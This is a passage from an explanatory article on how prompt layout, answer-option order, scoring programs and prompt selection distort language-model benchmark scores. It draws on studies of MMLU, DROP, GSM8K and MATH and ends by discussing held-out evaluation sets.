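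Over eleven classification tasks, the chosen orders beat the average order by a relative 13%, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to 67.8%, for example. On SST-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 rose from 66.8% to 81.8%, while the largest GPT-3 stayed at 93.9%. High entropy suggests only that a prompt avoids one kind of failure, since a prompt that assigned labels at random would also have high entropy. The measure suits tests in which the true labels are roughly balanced.

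### Order compared with the choice of examples

Much work on few-shot prompts focuses on choosing the right examples and treats their order as a detail. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared how much each affects accuracy. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples and ran each set in ten orders, always testing on the same 500 questions. They calculated the standard deviation of accuracy across orders with the set fixed, and across sets with the order fixed. They tested 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano.

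On average, changing the order of the examples gave a standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples themselves gave 2.3. The difference was clearer on tasks where the model writes out an answer, such as school mathematics, than on classification. The study's design may explain part of this. To keep the order the same across different sets, the researchers sorted the examples in each set and then applied the same permutation. They sorted classification examples by label, so the label pattern stayed the same from set to set. They sorted examples for the other tasks alphabetically, which gives different sets no shared pattern, so changing the examples there effectively changed the order too.

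An average standard deviation of 2 points is much smaller than the 40-point swings of 2021. The prompts were longer, with 8 to 28 examples, and most of the models were newer. Some cases were well above the average, such as Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, where the standard deviation across orders was 8.8 points.

A good order is easy to find with labelled development questions. On classification tasks, trying 16 to 32 orders recovered 98% of the best order's accuracy, and about 250 development questions were enough. The gain from tuning the order did not carry over to other tests. Across nine models on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, orders tuned on GSM8K averaged 43.9% and random orders 40.0%. Orders tuned on MATH, a harder mathematics test, scored 40.0% on GSM8K, the same as random orders.

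### The order of the answer options

The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can also change a model's answer. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, rearranged the options of every MMLU question so that the correct answer always had the same letter. They gave no solved examples, so examples could not have caused any bias.

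| Model | Original order | Always A | Always B | Always C | Always D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon-40B, instruction-tuned | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

LLaMA-30B beats GPT-3.5 when the correct answer is always A, but trails it by 20 points when the correct answer is always D. On 1,000 questions with correct answers spread evenly across the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%.

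A model that favours option A could be favouring the letter or the first place in the list, since A normally comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues attached the letters to the options in random order, so that B might come first and A third. GPT-3.5's imbalance between letters barely changed, with its standard deviation falling from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they removed the letters and asked for the text of the option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. The letter was therefore the main cause for GPT-3.5, and usually for the other models too, although LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B still leaned towards certain places in the list. Removing the letters usually lowers accuracy, so it is not much of a remedy.

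Their correction, PriDe, closely resembles contextual calibration. It assumes that

P(letter i) ∝ prior(letter i) × belief(option text at letter i)

The researchers take a small share of the questions, for example 5%, and rotate the options so that every text appears once at every letter. They average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations. Each letter has held the same four texts, so the belief terms add up to the same constant for every letter and only the prior differs. They correct the remaining questions by dividing each letter's probability by its prior, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. The aim was stability, but accuracy usually rose too, because more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The model mostly had low confidence in the answers that changed, and the new answer was typically its original second choice.

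Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, also link the effect to uncertainty. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, and report accuracy gaps of about 13 to 75 points between the best and worst order. They used the right answers to find the best and worst order separately for each question, so no single ordering of a test would produce such a gap. The gap is better read as the share of questions that a model answers correctly in some orders and incorrectly in others. This share was larger on tasks where the models made more errors.

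Both results follow from the arithmetic of the correction. Dividing by a prior subtracts a constant from the log-odds between two answers. The bias can therefore change the outcome only when the evidence favors one answer by less than that constant, which happens on few questions when the test is easy for the model.

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, shuffled the options of 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test and found no significant change in accuracy for any of eight reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 98.8% before and 98.7% after. Two small models, which scored around 60%, switched between right and wrong on a quarter or more of the questions, but the gains and losses cancelled out. These switches look like random variation rather than a bias towards particular letters.

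Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the MMLU experiment in which the correct answer always appears under the same letter. For Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, the accuracy gap between the best and worst letter was 56.9 points when the prompt contained five solved examples and asked for an immediate answer. Without examples the gap was 15.3 points, so the examples added most of the bias. Asking the model to reason step by step cut the gap to about 5 points. In the same two settings without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 had gaps of 2.2 and 3.6 points.

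### What a bias does to a baseline

An uncorrected bias produces a poor baseline. On AGNews with four examples, the small GPT-3 model scored 43.3% without calibration and 71.1% with it. Calibration's only extra input was an empty article, so the information behind the 28-point gain was already in the model's probabilities, but the ordinary scoring rule did not use it. Any new technique that happened to even out the model's answers could have shown a gain of up to 28 points over the uncalibrated score. Zhao and colleagues warn that studies of language models' knowledge may underestimate it for this reason.

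Whether all 28 points count as spurious is debatable, because it depends on whether calibration belongs in an ordinary set-up. Calibration takes a few lines of code and no labelled data, which is a good argument for including it when the model's probabilities are available. When they aren't, a researcher can ask the question with the options in several orders and take the majority answer. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka did this with ten random orders and gained up to 8 points for InstructGPT and between 0 and 2 for GPT-4.

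A technique can also remove a bias without its inventor noticing. *PageRecall* (2026) reports that its system for answering questions about scientific papers chose option D for 22 of 50 questions. Asking each question in three option orders and taking a vote raised accuracy on a development set from 85.4% to 90.2%, a gain the paper attributes to two changed answers. The developers knew they were correcting a bias, but if they hadn't counted the letters, they could have mistaken the gain for better reasoning about the papers.

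Tuning the example order for only one side of a comparison can also produce a spurious gain. In the *Order Matters* experiments, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.6% on DBPedia over random orders and 63.7% with an order chosen on development questions. A researcher who tuned the order for a new method but left the baseline's order random could report a 31-point gain even if the method did nothing.

The bias can reverse a comparison between models. On AGNews with no examples in the prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 63.2% with calibration and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 43.9% without it, so the small model appeared to be 19 points better. When both were calibrated, the large model was 11 points ahead.

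## How much of a score depends on how the answer is read?

Two scoring programs can mark the same model output differently. A program usually finds the answer in the text, rewrites it in a standard form, and compares it with the reference answer. A mistake at any step can lead it to mark a correct answer wrong. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Exact matching gives no credit unless the rewritten answer is identical to the reference.

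### Three programs for MMLU

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face traced the difference to the software. The leaderboard ran the LM Evaluation Harness, while Meta had adapted the program that MMLU's creators released. Stanford's HELM, another collection of benchmarks, had its own version of the test program. Hugging Face ran all three on the same models, with five solved examples in every prompt.

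The prompts differed slightly. In the original program, the planet question would look like this:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about astronomy.

Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus
B. Mercury
C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

The harness dropped the opening line and added two labels:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Choices:
A. Venus
B. Mercury
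C. Mars
D. Earth
Answer:
```

HELM kept the opening line and added "Question:" but not "Choices:".

The larger difference was in the scoring. The original program ranks the four letters. HELM checks whether the text the model writes is the correct letter. The January 2023 version of the harness ranked whole options, such as "B. Mercury", by their summed log-probabilities.

| Model | Original (letters) | HELM (written text) | Harness (whole options) |
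|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

LLaMA-65B led Falcon-40B by 7.8 points with the original program and trailed it by 3.9 with the harness. Whole-option scoring lowered the strong models' scores by up to 15 points but raised those of the weakest models, which were close to guessing when they had to pick a letter. Across the eight models Hugging Face tested, the average score was 42.3% with the original program, 42.6% with HELM and 40.2% with the harness, so the averages hide nearly all of the disagreement on individual models.

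The prompts differed too, so this comparison doesn't show that the scoring rule caused the whole gap. But the original program and HELM also used different prompts, and their scores were within 2.4 points of each other for every model.

Hugging Face points out that someone who had trained a perfect copy of LLaMA-65B and tested it with the harness would have thought the training had failed. Someone who used the harness's 48.8% as the baseline and tested a new technique with the original program would have added a spurious gain of 14.8 points. The harness's developers later changed it to match the original program.

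Hugging Face did not find a single best rule. Choosing the program with the highest average score would bring out the most ability, but ranking the letters also gives the model the allowed answers, which may help weak models too much. Because many closed models don't expose their probabilities, HELM's later MMLU ranking used written answers for every model. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, compared the ranking's results for 25 models with the developers' published scores. All eight closed models scored lower on HELM, by 1.4 to 5.0 points, while most of the open ones were within 2 points. Anthropic's 2024 Claude 3 models answered in full sentences despite the solved examples, so Mai and Liang had to add an instruction to give a single letter.

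### Why correct answers scored zero on DROP

Later in 2023, Hugging Face added DROP to its leaderboard. In this test, a model reads a passage and answers a question that requires a small calculation, such as counting or sorting. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on all the other tests. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard* post on DROP explains why.

DROP's main measure is the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision P is the share of words in the model's answer that are also in the reference, and recall R is the share of words in the reference that are also in the model's answer. Then

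F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In one example, the correct answer was 10. The model wrote "10", two line breaks, and then the start of a new passage, "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360". It had imitated the solved examples in its prompt, where a new passage follows each answer. The program then rewrote the output as follows.

1. It split the text at spaces and hyphens. Line breaks did not count as separators, so "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stayed together as one item.
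2. It removed punctuation, including the colon.
3. It converted every item that was a number to a decimal. The reference answer became "10.0". The model's "10" stayed as it was because it was still attached to "Passage".
4. It replaced the remaining line breaks with spaces. This finally separated "10" from "passage", but the number conversion was already over.

The model's list of words now contained "10" and the reference list contained only "10.0". Nothing overlapped, so the F1 score was zero.

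Even with the conversion fixed, the model's F1 score would have been only 0.25. Its list had seven items, including "census" and "2011.0", so matching "10" would have given a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/7. The list included extra words because the harness stopped the model at the first full stop rather than at the end of the line. Strong models were more likely to copy the layout of the examples and start a new passage, so their answers contained more extra words and scored lower.

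The same stopping rule cut off every decimal answer. When a model was about to write 12.25, the harness ended the answer at the full stop after "12", so no model on the leaderboard got a decimal answer right.

Hugging Face tried cutting the saved outputs at the first line break instead. The new scores agreed well with the models' averages on other tests, but this method could not restore digits that the models had not generated. In 10% of cases, the reference answer was a decimal and the output matched it only up to the decimal point. Including other answers that might have stopped early or gone wrong in the rewriting, more than half of the examples needed a new run. The last full update of the leaderboard had already used eight years of GPU time, much of it on DROP, so Hugging Face removed the test. These errors occurred even though the harness followed DROP's official code very closely.

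A similar fault affected GSM8K in 2024. The leaderboard's version of the harness stopped the model at any colon, but some models write a colon in the middle of their working. *GSM8K Evaluation has a serious bug/oversight*, a post by ArkaAbacus on the leaderboard's forum, reported that removing the colon from the stopping rule raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 85.8% to 90.9%, and Smaug, a model derived from it, from 67.8% to 88.9%. The leaderboard's staff knew of the problem, but they had frozen the code so that every model would face the same conditions, and they expected the overall ranking to be fair. However, the colon rule lowered the two models' scores by different amounts, which widened the gap between them from 2 points to 18.

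### Math-Verify and 3,751 models

Math answers are harder to grade than multiple-choice letters because the same value can be written in many ways. The leaderboard's MATH-Hard test used 1,324 of the most difficult problems in the MATH benchmark. The model saw five solved examples and had to end its response with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The grading program extracted the answer, converted it to a symbolic expression with SymPy, an algebra library, and compared it with the reference.

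Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes failures at each stage and shows how a replacement program, Math-Verify, handles the same answers.

| Stage | Answer | Old program | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding it | "So it's 1/9" | found nothing | 1/9 |
| Finding it | "he has 5 cars", with the 5 in a box | found nothing | 5 |
| Converting it | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 | 0 | the whole equation |
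| Converting it | 100% | found nothing | 1 |
| Comparing it | 1/3 against 0.333333 | different | equal |
| Comparing it | k = 1 against 1 | different | equal |

Hugging Face then rescored all 3,751 models submitted to the leaderboard. The average model was credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 points. Gains were larger in algebra (8.27 points), where answers are often sets of several solutions. A few models gained almost 90 points on an algebra subset.

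The average is again a poor guide to any one model. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek's models almost tripled. DeepSeek's models usually put the final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command that draws a frame around the answer, and the old program could not extract answers written that way. Models from Nvidia's AceMath family took over the top of the mathematics ranking, and some models rose 200 places or more on the overall leaderboard. The switch took three lines of code. Hugging Face had started investigating because Qwen's scores were far below those its developers reported. The same problem in a less prominent model could easily have gone unnoticed.

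A more tolerant program might also accept wrong answers. Hugging Face's post lists correct answers that the old program missed, but does not count wrong answers that the new one accepts. The doubled scores are still credible, because an answer in a box is easy for a person to check.

### A scorer can make a useless change look like progress

The choice of scorer still matters for newer models. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) applied three scoring methods to 4,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote for 500 MATH problems. The prompt asked for a last line beginning "Answer:", but Qwen3 models tend to put the answer in a box.

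- A program that looked only for the "Answer:" line and compared the text gave 18.55%.
- The same program gave 78.15% when it also looked in boxes.
- Math-Verify, which checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal, gave 96.35%.

The last step recovered answers such as 0.5 for 1/2 and 2√2 for √8. On problems from AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers, the step added only 1 to 3 points.

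The post's developers had also trained the model to write shorter solutions. Training appeared to raise the score from 18.55% to 84.97% with the strictest program, but with Math-Verify the score fell from 96.35% to 93.00%. The trained model wrote plainer answers and put them more often on the "Answer:" line, where the strict program could find them. Math-Verify missed some of these plain answers. A rule that read both forms recovered another 3.23 points for the trained model and less than one point for the original. Accuracy was therefore almost unchanged after training, although the strict program showed a gain of 66 points.

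Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, found the same pattern with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Strozzi trained it on worked solutions that ended in a line beginning "ANSWER:" and tested it on 200 reasoning tasks before and after training. The score rose from 0% to 83.5% when a program required this line on most tasks, but only from 85.0% to 92.0% when a second model judged every answer. The missing line cannot fully explain the 0% score, because a model judged 33 of the 200 tasks even in the strict set-up. Something else probably went wrong in that run, which makes it an even poorer baseline.

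Gains from more elaborate methods can have the same cause. A language model normally passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. One 2026 method, Polar, added a small network that chose which layers to skip or repeat for each question, and its developers reported higher accuracy. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* and found that the small network helped only where the original prompt had led models to write answers in a form that the scorer could not use. Using one fixed sequence of skips and repeats for every question did better. With a prompt that already set the answer format, the small network's first choice on all six models was the ordinary sequence of layers, so that choice no longer produced a gain.

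### How much of the difference is readability?

These cases don't show how often unreadable answers cause differences between prompts. *Format Sensitivity Index* measured this with four instruction-tuned models and seven question-answering tests, including ARC-Challenge and GSM8K. The study kept each question the same and changed the wrapper, the surrounding instructions on how to write the answer. The five wrappers asked for the answer alone, JSON (a notation with named fields that software can read), labelled lines, labelled lines between markers, or some working followed by an answer line. With 200 questions per test and five runs per question, this gave 140,000 answers.

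The study's Format Sensitivity Index (FSI) is the spread in one model's performance on one test across the five wrappers. A normalised version divides FSI by the model's average accuracy over the wrappers. An answer is parseable if the scoring program can extract something from it, and the Parseability Sensitivity Index (PSI) is the highest share of parseable answers with any wrapper minus the lowest. The table gives averages over the seven tests, with FSI and PSI in points.

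| Model | FSI | PSI | Normalised FSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 | 2.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 | 0.60 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had a spread more than twice its average score. Asked for JSON without any other markup, it began 85.3% of its answers with a code fence, the row of backticks that marks a block of code. The program could parse 2.8% of its answers, and accuracy was 0.7%. Any of the unparseable answers might have been right, so the true share of correct answers could lie anywhere between 0.7% and 97.9%, and the score is almost no evidence of what Phi-4 knows.

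Over all 140 combinations of model, test and wrapper, the correlation between parseability and accuracy was 0.825. The study then fitted a regression that allowed for differences between models, tests and wrappers:

A = βP + (model effect) + (test effect) + (wrapper effect) + error

Here A is accuracy and P is the share of parseable answers. The estimate of β was 0.819, so accuracy was about 8 points higher for each 10-point increase in parseability. Parseability accounted for 82% of the variation that the other three effects did not explain.

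Part of the correlation between parseability and accuracy comes from the scoring. The program marks every unparseable answer wrong, so accuracy can never exceed parseability, and the two would correlate highly even if the wrappers had no effect on the models' reasoning. For these models, changing the wrapper mostly changed whether the program could read the answer. Some wrappers also raised accuracy when nearly all answers were already readable, so readability does not explain the whole effect. The study tested only four models and limited every answer to 24 tokens, which left little room for working. Its results show how much the effect can vary between models, but not how large it usually is.

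### Is following the format part of the test?

A developer could object that Phi-4 failed to do what the prompt asked, and that following instructions is an ability worth measuring. For some uses, the developer would be right. If a company's software passes the model's output straight to a database, an extra row of backticks can break the software even when the value inside is correct. *FireBench* (2026) tests this kind of reliability for business software, and no model scored above 75% overall. Strict scoring is appropriate there because the person choosing a model wants to know how often its output will work without repair.

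The objection does not apply when the scorer misreads an answer given in an acceptable form. The model that wrote "10" on DROP had copied the layout of its examples, and no instruction forbade writing 0.5 for one half. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program, used for a multilingual mathematics test, that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the program would turn a correct "1.000" (one thousand) into 1.

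*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) ran 36 open models on 15 tests and asked them to end with a line beginning "Final answer:". It compared the scores from a pattern search with the verdicts of a judge model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. It also separated answers the search couldn't extract from those it extracted but compared wrongly with the reference. Gemma-3-27B almost always followed the format when it had to find answers in a passage, but it still lost 28.7 points under the pattern search. All of that loss came from the comparison step, often because the model's answers were wordier than the reference.

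Real failures to follow the format can also make mathematics scores misleading. In the same study, Llama-3-70B lost 30.4 points on mathematics, nearly all because of unreadable answers, while the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family lost only 5.4. Comparing their scores would therefore give a wrong idea of how much better the larger model is at mathematics. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues accept that keeping to a format is an important ability, but argue that it should not distort the measurement of a different one. Bean and colleagues make the general argument using construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the ability it is supposed to measure. The distinction matters because a clearer instruction or a better extraction rule can quickly fix a format failure but cannot improve a model's mathematical ability.

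A harder case is when the requested format makes the answer itself worse. In *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models an instruction, taken from a reinforcement learning dataset, that asks for an "Answer:" line. Qwen3-32B scored 52.8% on the 500 MATH problems, against 82.4% when asked for a boxed answer. Across three tests, only 2.7% of its outputs had a correct boxed answer that the program missed. The researchers suspect that the instruction also harmed the model's reasoning. However, the two set-ups used different comparison rules, and the "Answer:" rule required an exact text match, so marking errors may still explain some of the remaining loss.

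*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) separated these effects better by using a prose prompt that asked for the same contents as the JSON prompt. On 100 hard MATH problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with JSON. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three. Fan reports no parsing failures, but the parser took the last number in the text whenever it found no proper answer, so it could extract a number from an unfinished output. Most of Haiku's loss came from outputs that hit the length limit. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence that JSON itself lowers accuracy, because the model lost 28 points with JSON even when a limit four times as long let it finish every answer.

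When the models reasoned freely before writing the JSON, Haiku recovered 80% of the lost accuracy and GPT-4o-mini recovered 87%. A person who needs GPT-4o-mini to output only JSON should expect the lower score, but a test of its mathematics should use the higher one, which measures what the model can work out without filling in fields at the same time.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing separately whether the model can follow the format, and letting it retry after a format error. *Format Sensitivity Index* recommends reporting the share of parseable answers alongside accuracy. A second model can replace the pattern search, but Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared model-based extractors with human readers and found that the extractors make mistakes too. Researchers who use one still need to mark a sample of answers by hand.

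## How can a real prompting gain be told from a repaired baseline?

A reported gain T − B, the prompting technique's score minus the baseline's, combines a real gain, T − O, with a repair of the baseline, O − B, where O is the score with an ordinary prompt that works. Separating the two requires a value for O, which papers rarely report, so someone has to measure it afterward. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) did this for GPT-3's translation ability in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*.

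### GPT-3 and the translation prompt

Brown and colleagues had reported that GPT-3 translated far better with solved examples in the prompt. For French to English, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 22.4 with no examples and 38.3 with 64. These are BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The two prompts differed in more than the examples, however. The zero-shot prompt was a question:

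```
Q: What is the English translation of <French sentence>
A:
```

The few-shot prompt used an equals sign:

```
<French sentence> = <English sentence>
<French sentence> =
```

Reynolds and McDonell reran OpenAI's prompts through the company's public interface, and then tried a format that only names the two languages:

```
French: <French sentence>
English:
```

They used two models called Curie and Babbage, which they took to be the versions with 13 and 6.7 billion parameters.

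| Model and format | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie, OpenAI's prompts | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Curie, plain labels | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
| Babbage, OpenAI's prompts | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 |
| Babbage, plain labels | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 |

Ten examples raised the scores of both Curie and Babbage by 9.2 points with OpenAI's prompts. With the plain labels, they raised Curie's score by 0.1 points and Babbage's by 0.6.

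Given OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, GPT-3 often did not attempt a translation. Instead, it continued with another French sentence, or printed blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that the examples in few-shot prompts mainly told the model which task to do, and that GPT-3 already knew how to translate. They recommend that benchmarks report scores both with and without the cases where the model never attempted the task.

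Adding a single example to the plain format made performance worse. Reynolds and McDonell found that the model sometimes read the example and the test sentence as parts of one story, so the content of the example leaked into the translation.

### Why the comparison needs four scores

A two-by-two design runs the old and the new format, each with and without the technique. For Curie, the four scores give these differences:

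repair of the format, without examples: 33.3 − 18.7 = 14.6

gain from ten examples, OpenAI's prompts: 27.9 − 18.7 = 9.2

gain from ten examples, plain labels: 33.4 − 33.3 = 0.1

The best set-up scores 33.4 and the worst 18.7, a difference of 14.7 points. The repair accounts for 14.6 of those points and the examples for 0.1.

If Reynolds and McDonell had repaired only the baseline, they would have compared its score of 33.3 with the few-shot prompt's 27.9 and concluded that examples lower the score by 5.4 points. They also needed to test the few-shot prompt with the plain labels, which showed that the examples do no harm.

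A gain over a poor baseline can still be real. Suppose ten examples had raised the plain format from 33.3 to 42.5. The gain would then be 9.2 points in both formats, and all of it would be due to the examples, even though the original baseline was 14.6 points too low. The fourth score, for the technique in the good format, distinguishes this case from the one that Reynolds and McDonell found.

OpenAI's prompts changed layout between zero examples and one, so the study's own design is not a perfect two-by-two. Some of the 9.2 points may come from replacing the question with an equals sign. A clean test would also have tried the equals-sign layout with no examples.

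The experiment also covers only one language pair in one direction. The interface could not take 64 examples, so Reynolds and McDonell stopped at ten, and OpenAI's published 64-example score of 38.3 is 5 points above anything they got from Curie. If the two sets of scores were comparable, the published gain of 15.9 points would be 10.9 points of baseline repair and 5.0 points of new gain. They probably aren't comparable, since the rerun gave lower scores than OpenAI's for the same prompts (24.1 against 31.4 with one example). Reynolds and McDonell suggest changes to the interface or unknown settings as the reason. They also write that small changes in format would improve most of GPT-3's worst zero-shot results, especially in question answering, but they give no scores.

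The same subtraction works on newer models. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, ran six models on seven benchmarks with HELM's usual zero-shot prompt and with prompts from two optimizers, programs that assemble many candidate prompts, score them on practice questions and keep the best. The average score was 60.5% with HELM's prompt and 66.3% with the optimizers' prompts. A plain request to reason step by step, without any search, gave 66.2%. If that request counts as an ordinary prompt, 5.7 points of the optimizers' 5.8-point gain are baseline repair and 0.1 is new.

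### The best of ten equally good prompts

Luck can add to a reported gain as well, because every score comes from a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on the whole pool, is then

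SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

for accuracy p on n questions. GPQA Diamond, a popular test of graduate-level science, has 198 questions. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.25 / 198), or about 3.6 points.

Suppose a researcher writes ten equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and runs each on those 198 questions. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest will on average be 1.54 standard errors above 50%, or about 55.5%. A researcher who compares that prompt with an equally good baseline that had one attempt will, on average, report a gain of about 5.5 points. This gain grows slowly with the number of attempts, to about 6.3 points for 16 prompts and 8.9 for 100.

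The split of the gain therefore needs another term:

measured gain = (T − O) + (O − B) + (luck of T − luck of B)

Chance raises T's score on average if the researcher picks the winner by its test score, but the effect of chance averages out to zero if the researcher fixes both prompts in advance.

The 5.5-point figure assumes that the ten scores vary independently, but all ten prompts are tested on the same questions with the same model, which tends to get the same ones wrong. If the correlation between any two prompts' results is ρ, the best prompt's advantage is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). That leaves 3.9 points at a correlation of 0.5 and 2.4 at 0.8. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) use this kind of overlap to explain why ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, stayed useful after years of heavy reuse. They found that ImageNet models agreed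 with each other far more than their accuracies alone would imply, and proved that such similarity limits how much a reused test set can mislead.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own prompts. In each round, a small Qwen model saw its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, and wrote four new versions. The program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. The researchers then scored the instructions on 600 other questions. For the best of K candidates in a round, their model of the process gives

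expected overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, h² is the share of the variance in those scores that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, which is 1.03 for four candidates. If the candidates are equally good, h² is zero and the formula reduces to the calculation above. If they differ a lot, most of the winner's lead is real.

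In these loops, most of the apparent prompting gain was often not real. When the program chose the winning prompt using 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of its lead over the average candidate remained on fresh questions. After several rounds with the same 16 questions, the loop's own score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang registered their study plan in advance, so they could not choose the analysis after seeing the results.

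The problem also affects the optimizers that researchers use in practice. With 16 practice questions, the internal score overstated the gain by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2, one of the two optimizers that Aali and colleagues tested.

### Separate questions for choosing and for scoring

The standard remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this matters even though prompting involves no training, because the bias comes from selecting and evaluating on the same data. Choosing among ten versions of a questionnaire and evaluating the chosen one on the same data would produce the same bias.

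Aali and colleagues followed this rule, and neither optimizer saw the test questions. However, their headline average gain of 6 points has some selection bias, because it uses the prompting method with the best test score for each model. The bias is probably small, since they compared only five methods on thousands of questions.

The set used to choose a prompt must also be large enough. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Aali and colleagues compared candidate prompts on only 35 questions. MIPROv2 picked a prompt for Llama-3.3-70B that scored 56.5% on the test set, against 68.5% for the plain step-by-step request and 64.7% for HELM's prompt. At 65% accuracy, the standard error on 35 questions is about 8 points, so a weak prompt could easily have scored highest. Scoring the chosen prompt on a separate test set exposed the bad choice.

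A small final set has the same weakness. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used. This removed the bias on average, but a single estimate of the gain was still off by about 6 points. Unused questions also do little to improve the search. When Hu and Tang tried stricter rules for accepting a rewrite, such as requiring a significance test, the final instructions were not reliably better.

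A fair comparison also has to count the questions used to tune each prompt. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) point out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that many prompts described as using a handful of examples were worded with the help of a much larger labelled set. They call this tuned few-shot learning, as opposed to true few-shot learning, where the researcher has only the handful of examples.

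"True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models" tests how well a prompt can be chosen using only a few solved examples. It uses a fact-retrieval benchmark with 41 types of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with about 12 prompts and five solved examples for each type. The nine models range from a very small one to the largest GPT-3. Prompts were chosen with the five examples alone, for instance by hiding each example in turn and checking how well the model predicted it from the other four. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt on average, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For most model sizes, the chosen prompt beat a random one only about 56% of the time. Part of the 5 to 7 points may be luck, because the best prompt was picked by its score on about 120 held-out questions per type of fact.

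Perez and colleagues conclude that earlier work overestimated what language models can do with a few examples. They argue that a prompt tuned on many labelled questions should be compared with methods trained on the same total number. Otherwise the prompt's measured gain includes the benefit of labelled questions that the baseline never had.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, point out that a tuned score might describe either the prompt that looked best on one sample or the accuracy to expect on new questions after running the same search with the same budget. Only the second helps someone deciding whether to adopt the technique. To estimate it more closely, they freeze the shortlist of prompts from a search and repeatedly split a separate pool of questions at random. In each split, they use one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the result,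 then average the scores over all the splits. On MMLU-Pro with eleven open models, this way of reporting could change whether a tuned system appeared to beat the default.

### Equal search and equal computation

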